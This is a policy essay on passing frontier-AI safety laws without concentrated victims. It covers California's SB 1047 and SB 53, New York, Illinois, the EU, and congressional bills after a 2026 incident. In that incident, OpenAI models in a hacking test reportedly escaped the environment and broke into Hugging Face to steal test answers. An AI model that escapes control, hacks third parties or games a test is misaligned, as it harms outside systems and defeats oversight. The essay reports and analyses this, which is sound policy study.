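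SB 1047 therefore had three of the main features of Sarbanes–Oxley: a new public body, independent auditors and executives who vouch for their company in writing. California's legislature passed it in August 2024, although its supporters had no victims to point to. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The 48 Assembly votes were six short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

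### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether people used a system in risky settings, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions. He wrote less about the burden on industry, but warned that the bill might curtail innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

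His position on speculative harm was mixed. He wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and said he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". But he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

Other opponents argued more openly that the danger was hypothetical. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Newsom with several colleagues that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The letter, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), also warned of unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill out of concern for innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it,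 according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that scope was not the deciding reason for his veto of SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. He signed it even though business groups objected, as he had to SB 1047, that small companies can build dangerous models too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records their objection. The catastrophe was also still a prediction in 2025, although tests had by then produced more examples of models that deceived people or evaded oversight. The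 biggest difference between the two bills was how much they required of companies.

That October, after teenagers had died, he chose the milder chatbot bill, which suggests that he preferred lighter rules whether or not there were victims.

### What the laws require

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A fall in share value does not count as damage, so the law would not cover a loss like that of Enron's shareholders, however large.

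A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

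New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors agreed to amend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, so that a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. A new state office will have the power to make rules under the Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

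Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (anintent, 2026), citing NBC News, reports votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. The audits do not begin until 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

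California took up outside checks again in September 2026 with two measures, AB 1405 and SB 813. As first proposed, AB 1405 would have had AI auditors register with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. The first version of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. It would also have given the makers of certified models a defence against injury lawsuits, making it harder for future victims to win compensation. California took up the regulation of AI auditors before most of the audits had started, while Congress created a regulator for company auditors only after Arthur Andersen had failed as Enron's auditor.

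The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. All providers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, regulators can also consider other measures, such as how many businesses use the model.

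| Law | Main duties apply to | Deadline for incident reports | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
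| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The state laws may have a wide effect because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. However, a federal law could displace this standard.

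### Who took the place of victims

Newsom supplied the first substitute himself when he asked three scholars in September 2024 to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports and outside evaluation. It did not support or oppose any particular bill.

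The experts' report helped Wiener most by defining evidence to include "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis". Newsom had asked for evidence, and experts he had chosen told him it could come from simulations, tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. A bill could meet that standard before anyone had been hurt. Newsom would also have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed advice he had requested.

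Wiener, the policy entrepreneur in this case, introduced SB 53 just over three months after the veto, and its narrow first version passed the Senate 37–0. He added the disclosure duties after the experts reported in June, and the final bill passed the Senate 29–8. Wiener had a governor who had publicly promised to find a better bill, but he lacked the scandal that entrepreneurs in James Q. Wilson's account usually use against an industry.

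On the day Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action pledged in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that supporters would keep working on legislation. Two of the three groups then sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project. More than fifty organisations registered their support for SB 53, while nine opposed it or wanted it changed.

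The bill's supporters included unions, researchers worried about extinction, and children's online safety groups such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The children's safety groups often speak for families who blame technology for harm to their children, so real victims may have had some influence on a law about harms that had not yet happened. Their influence was probably small, since an organisation can sign a letter of support without doing any further work for the bill.

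Anthropic was the only developer of frontier models on either list. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, the company praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and stop companies from cutting back on safety to compete.

Large firms have welcomed regulation for similar reasons before, as the meatpackers did in 1906. But SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its duties, so it is hard to see as a way to burden smaller rivals. Anthropic's support mattered more because it divided the industry, and legislators could no longer assume that voting for the bill meant opposing AI companies.

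The industry was more deeply divided in Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Trade groups criticised the bill over liability, the lack of settled standards and its effect on openly released models.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted European legislators to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no specific rules for these models. The release resembled a focusing event, even though it had not injured anyone.

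The OpenAI board crisis also played a small part in the European debate. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, proposed leaving foundation models mostly to self-regulation. OpenAI's board fired Altman at almost the same time. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, cited the episode as a reason not to rely on voluntary agreements, and the negotiators settled on binding rules in December. The Parliament had wanted such rules since June, so the crisis probably did not change the outcome. It did give supporters of binding rules a timely argument, even though it had no group of victims comparable to Enron's pensioners.

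### Did they pass because they require so little?

People who believe reform needs victims can reply that these laws passed because companies had little objection to them. The two California bills allow a fairly direct test of that explanation, because they had the same author, went to the same governor and addressed the same kind of predicted catastrophe.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
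|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Company chooses the content but must follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch the model off | No such duty |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the company has published its report |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
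| Executive's signature | Yearly statement of compliance | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt | Within 15 days, mostly only after injury or damage |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on serious risks |
| Cloud computing companies | Must identify large customers and be able to cut them off | No such duty |
| State oversight | Nine-member board with a role in making rules | Yearly advice to the legislature on definitions |
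| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, plays down the difference by arguing that the vetoed bill mostly told companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a much better description of SB 53. Under SB 1047 a court could have found that a company's policy was not good enough, and the company could not lawfully have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 leaves both judgments to the company.

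SB 1047, the earlier bill, also allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect. SB 1047's percentage penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for failing to publish a report.

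The amendments to SB 53 also support the reply. Earlier versions required audits from 2030, set penalties of up to $10 million and counted companies with revenue above $100 million as large developers. Wiener gave up all three to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called what remained "very light-touch".

The reply is largely right about California. Lighter duties made the law easier to pass, and it kept none of the three features that SB 1047 shared with Sarbanes–Oxley. But the law still has some force because it turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A company must publish and explain any significant change to its framework, so it can no longer quietly drop a published safeguard when a competitor releases a better model. The weakness is that a company worried about fines can promise less in the first place.

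Illinois and the EU fit the reply less well. Illinois kept the yearly audits that California had dropped, and no member of its House voted against them. The audits check whether a company complies with the law, which may not establish whether its models are safe enough, but they do have an outsider check claims that the public would otherwise have to take on trust. In the EU, a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, far more than any of the American state laws allows.

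The stricter laws may also have passed because their costs fall mostly on companies based elsewhere. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, and most of those that Europe regulates are American. Newsom had more jobs and tax revenue to lose. This fits Callander's view that an industry's political strength depends partly on where its voters live. The explanation does not fit New York, which also has few of the leading developers but still cut its penalties by 90%.

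These laws are limited evidence about Congress, because Democrats controlled the government of all three states and none of the state bills faced the Senate rules that let one objector delay a measure. However, the unanimous vote in the Illinois House shows that Republicans will support a frontier-safety law when companies accept it. Congress has passed no law of this kind. On the evidence so far, legislatures can act on speculative harm, but the American bills became much less demanding before governors would sign them. Only parts of SB 1047 have returned, as audits in Illinois and a supervisory office in New York.

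### Should lawmakers wait for evidence of harm?

The argument over SB 1047 was also about what lawmakers should know before they act. Casper and colleagues collect statements from people who want firmer evidence first. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that probability estimates for a catastrophe from highly advanced AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should respond to risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

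These critics have a point, because people can imagine more disasters than a legislature can prepare for. Their proposed standard also does not require anyone to be hurt first. A laboratory test showing that a model helps novices make a weapon much more than a search engine does could satisfy Casado.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some effects of AI on society are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so researchers study them less. There is also no record of an unprecedented failure until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers to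 overlook the warnings.

They conclude that the first rules should make companies document, test and disclose, so that governments can decide later whether to restrict anything. They propose 15 such goals and find that the United States, the EU and five other countries could all do more to meet them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", from an international report on AI safety. Early measures may prove unnecessary, but a government that waits may run out of time.

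This answer supports SB 53 much better than SB 1047's ban on risky releases. Publishing test results is a fairly small burden on a company if the fears prove groundless, and the results are useful either way. A ban might keep a harmless and valuable model off the market, so it needs a stronger justification. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if more restrictive rules require stronger evidence.

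Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for evidence with the way tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used scientific doubt to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is selective, because it includes only industries whose critics turned out to be right. It also suggests that the existence of victims does not settle disputes about cause. Smoking had killed many Americans by 1965, and the industry could still insist that the cause was unproven, much as OpenAI now denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death.

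They are also suspicious of the seventeen researchers, because five had ties to companies that AI rules might affect and the article did not disclose those ties. They are right to criticize the missing disclosure, but events in California weaken the suspicion that such researchers only want delay. Bommasani and two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California Report, which accepted prediction as evidence and recommended disclosure rules. Newsom's request for evidence led to a report in nine months and a law in a year.

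It is less certain how much new evidence SB 53 will produce. Companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the state keeps their summaries of internal risks confidential. The public will see only combined, anonymous figures on incidents, in yearly reports that begin in 2027. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including the theft of a model. SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer that lost control of a model in some other way, and regained it before anyone was hurt, would usually not have to report it. Such an incident would be comparable to the stuck valve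 at Davis-Besse, which could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

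## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and the response of Congress

An incident of roughly this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had relaxed the models' usual restrictions for the test. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models took tens of thousands of automated actions to try to steal the answers to the test. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this. That year, AI agents also used a government portal to gain access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

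### Who was harmed

Hugging Face was the clearest victim. It reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. But it found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Developers who download from the site therefore had no obvious loss to complain about.

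Hugging Face did not campaign for a law either. Kahn and Forlini report that neither company called for more regulation, and that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted fewer restrictions on models. The leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack, because studying an attack resembles preparing one. The staff instead used a Chinese model that they could run on their own servers. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models, which Hugging Face hosts as part of its business. Olson's theory predicts roughly this behaviour. An injured company looks for the remedy that helps it most, and a law on testing frontier models would have helped everyone else about as much as it helped Hugging Face.

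The Medicare incident came closer to harming a recognisable group, since a health insurer's files usually concern particular people. But no patient is known to have lost money or treatment because of it. Australia held a hearing on it, and no new Australian law is known to have followed.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face break-in "caused real-world harm". He is right in that a company had intruders in its systems and had to get them out. But the break-in left no ruined victim to testify before a committee, as Charles Prestwood did before senators after Enron, so for the politics of reform both incidents count as near misses.

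### Two bills in two days

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors had done most of the work on the bills before they could have heard of the near miss, though Congress seemed to be reacting to it with unusual speed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft of the Great American AI Act |
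| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, by OpenAI's later account |
| 13 July | Date on the draft text of the Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried it out |
| 23 July | The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act are introduced |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the day it appeared. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The July bill kept all three duties in some form. A survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And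 Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dates the FRONTIER Act to June, when only the draft had appeared.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power may be newer than the rest of the bill, because Lau and colleagues do not mention it in their account of the June draft. But the draft was 269 pages long and their account is short, so they had to leave a lot out. Two days would also have been very little time to design such a power. According to WLRN's list of bills, a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess AI companies. The bill would therefore set up a regulator of auditors, as Sarbanes–Oxley did.

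Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a finished draft of the Kill Switch Act three days before the public knew of any break-in. They cited the incident when they introduced the bill, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, called the danger "no longer theoretical". The break-in cannot have been the reason they wrote the bill, but it gave them a vivid example and perhaps a reason to hurry.

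This sequence fits Kingdon's theory closely. It also limits how much can be attributed to the near miss, since both bills would probably have appeared within a few months without it, though they would have attracted less notice.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the break-in?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing and that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop its systems, cut off users and report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order the company to restrict or shut down a system. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20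 million a day.

A covered incident occurs when an AI system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, conceals its abilities or actions from those monitoring it, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Only the last of these four kinds requires actual harm. Lieu and Moran would thus allow a federal order after a near miss, whereas three of the four categories in California's SB 53 require actual harm.

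However, the definition covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its faults. The Hugging Face break-in began during such a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a second doubt, because the bill covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

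The second doubt is weaker. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, widely available on 9 July. The bill also defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing. The requirement to offer the technology to others applies to the company, and OpenAI would easily meet it.

The exclusion for tests is a more serious obstacle. A government lawyer could argue that it does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the models did their damage after leaving it. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. OpenAI's argument is stronger, because the models were still working on the test when they broke into Hugging Face. It also fits the press release from Lieu's office, which refers to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue.

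The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and a developer that had to report every instance to the government might test less. An amendment could keep the exclusion for behaviour inside the test and end it once a model reaches someone else's systems. Lieu and Moran settled the wording before they knew a test could go wrong in this way, and they are not known to have proposed such a change since.

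### Bills written after the break-in

Several later proposals dealt more clearly with agents that hack. On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face incident. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work out how organisations should track and control AI agents. Crowell & Moring also describe a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy and a House bill by Trahan. Both would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents.

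Like the chatbot laws that followed the suicides, these bills address the product and the kind of harm that had been in the news. A near miss can evidently narrow lawmakers' attention as much as a death does. The broader bills on frontier safety mostly came from people already working on them. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their evaluation bill in 2025, and John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill from 2023.

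The most drastic response came from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat. In July Casar was one of the first lawmakers to react to the break-in, calling for mandatory independent tests and disclosure of incidents. By September he and Sanders were proposing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

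### The alarm in September

AI became an urgent matter for Congress as a whole only seven weeks after the break-in, once Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on 12 September urging slower development. Solender reports that such warnings revived existing proposals, including the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" that AI agents could wreak havoc on computer networks.

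On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, argued that Congress was waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, another Democrat, was pushing both parties to act. Johnson had already said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House began a six-week recess.

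Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Many people who do not support him are also suspicious of the warnings. Kahn and Forlini note that many critics regard AI companies' warnings as marketing, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds capable.

The suspicion that AI companies use near misses to impress customers makes these incidents easier to discount than other accidents. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island raised no such suspicion about the utility. But the suspicion fits the Hugging Face incident poorly, because the victim disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI said whose models had carried it out.

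Solender points out that Republicans and Democrats now pass major laws together mostly after crises. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that followed the COVID-19 pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Both crises killed people, so they are rather poor precedents for a break-in that hurt nobody.

### What the executive branch did

The Trump administration had reacted more forcefully to test results in June than it did to the break-in in July. In early June, Trump signed an order that invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a compulsory licence. Soon afterwards, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the restrictions were export controls that barred only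 foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

After the break-in, by contrast, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The government had taken a model offline in June because of a laboratory finding about what it might do, but issued no public order after an actual intrusion. The difference probably had little to do with harm. In June the government could use export controls, and the danger lay in a product that foreigners could use. In July the failure was inside one company's laboratory, where no federal agency had clear authority.

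Two inquiries became public in September. Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the break-in, and on September 30 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the Commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so that near miss cannot explain the Commission's inquiry.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Sarbanes–Oxley covered the same three subjects, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also lacks the kind of regulator that backed the nuclear utilities' self-policing after Three Mile Island.

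The accord still has some significance, because it came without any victims, within three weeks of the resignation, from a president who had just called the danger a hoax. It also gave members of Congress who did not want to legislate a reason to wait to see whether it worked.

### The dispute over state laws

Large AI companies would generally prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, which gives them a reason unrelated to victims to want Congress to act. It also makes preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, the most likely subject of a bargain.

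Every attempt in Congress to override state AI laws had failed before the break-in. After the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year freeze in July 2025, House leaders considered putting one into that year's defence bill. They gave up in December because Democrats and several Republicans objected (Broadband Breakfast, *Scalise*, 2025). Trump then signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records opposition from members of both parties, including Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor.

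The White House also lobbied against individual bills. In February 2026 it told Republican leaders in Utah's senate that a frontier-safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, was "unfixable". A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he was one of 203 state legislators who signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act.

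The FRONTIER Act was narrower than the freeze. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover these same subjects, and Trahan's office confirmed that the bill would move those laws to the federal level. States would therefore lose their laws against catastrophe but keep the rules listed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), including those that protect minors.

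On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a different clause. It would make the federal law a floor, so state laws that protected people better would stand and weaker ones would give way. The original clause would have made it a ceiling. Lau and colleagues report that she also wanted wider incident reports, and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him.

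The rewrite takes away most of what companies stood to gain. At a debate in Washington on 1 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026), Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA asked for a single national standard and warned that small businesses would suffer most from conflicting rules. CCIA estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, but objected to any three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

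A frontier-safety law with a ceiling might have passed because the companies it regulated wanted it. Trahan's new version sets a floor instead, so its supporters have to get the votes through public pressure, a Democratic majority or another incident. It would probably do more for safety if it passed, but it is less likely to pass.

### The midterms and the closing session

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. According to Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question combined two subjects, and data centres have something close to concentrated victims in the neighbours who face higher electricity bills, noise and construction. In the same elections voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to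 restrict data centres. The poll cannot separate voters concerned about a nearby data centre from those concerned about a model escaping from its developer, so it does not show that an issue without concentrated victims influenced 56% of voters.

Other polls do not show how much the break-in changed people's minds. Lieu's office cited a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a compulsory shutdown capability. Few people oppose an off switch, however, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. The October 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act, not what they supported. Measuring the change fairly would require asking the same question before and after July.

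The new Congress will have more members who were ready for an event like the break-in. Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier-safety bills, won a House seat. More than two dozen members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by George Whitesides, Beyer and Moran. Lau and colleagues explain that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus intends to use its contacts in industry and intelligence to find the cause and advise Congress on a response. The caucus might reduce the advantage a company gains by learning of an incident first.

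But the incoming committee chairs were already lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a Trump veto.

In the session after the elections, the outgoing Congress did very little about frontier AI. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. When December began, neither that bill nor the Kill Switch Act had left committee. Lieu still argued that Congress could pass his bill before the session ended. Both bills will lapse on 3 January if Congress does not pass them. Leaders of both parties did support adding new limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill.

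The AI-related measure that got furthest, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would speed up permits for data centres, energy projects and other construction on federal land, though it would also direct regulators to protect electricity customers from some of the cost. The Senate passed it on 20 November by 62 votes to 33, with 14 Democrats in favour. The House voted to begin debate on 1 December. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) reports that the House had not held the final vote by that afternoon.

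Tribal leaders from New Mexico had travelled to the House chamber to oppose the bill because they feared it would weaken their say over projects near sacred sites. They were organised, recognisable and had a lot to lose, although not every tribe agreed with them, and the bill kept moving. The developers they faced had just as much at stake. Sponsors of frontier-safety bills face companies with similar resources, but have no such delegation to bring.

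### Can a near miss be enough?

Before 2026, people who worked on AI safety had argued for years about whether a near miss would lead to regulation. In 2025 Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thought most of her colleagues expected far too much from one. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* she imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. On her account, even mass death might not lead to a law, so the lack of victims is not the main problem.

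Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what would show that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and can see what to do next. The Hugging Face break-in met all three conditions for Lieu, Casar and Hawley. Researchers had long predicted that a model would pursue a goal nobody had given it, OpenAI confirmed within days that this had happened, and bills were ready. The break-in did not meet the first condition for Johnson or Trump, who had never accepted the prediction. These different reactions are decent evidence for her view that preparation matters more than the event.

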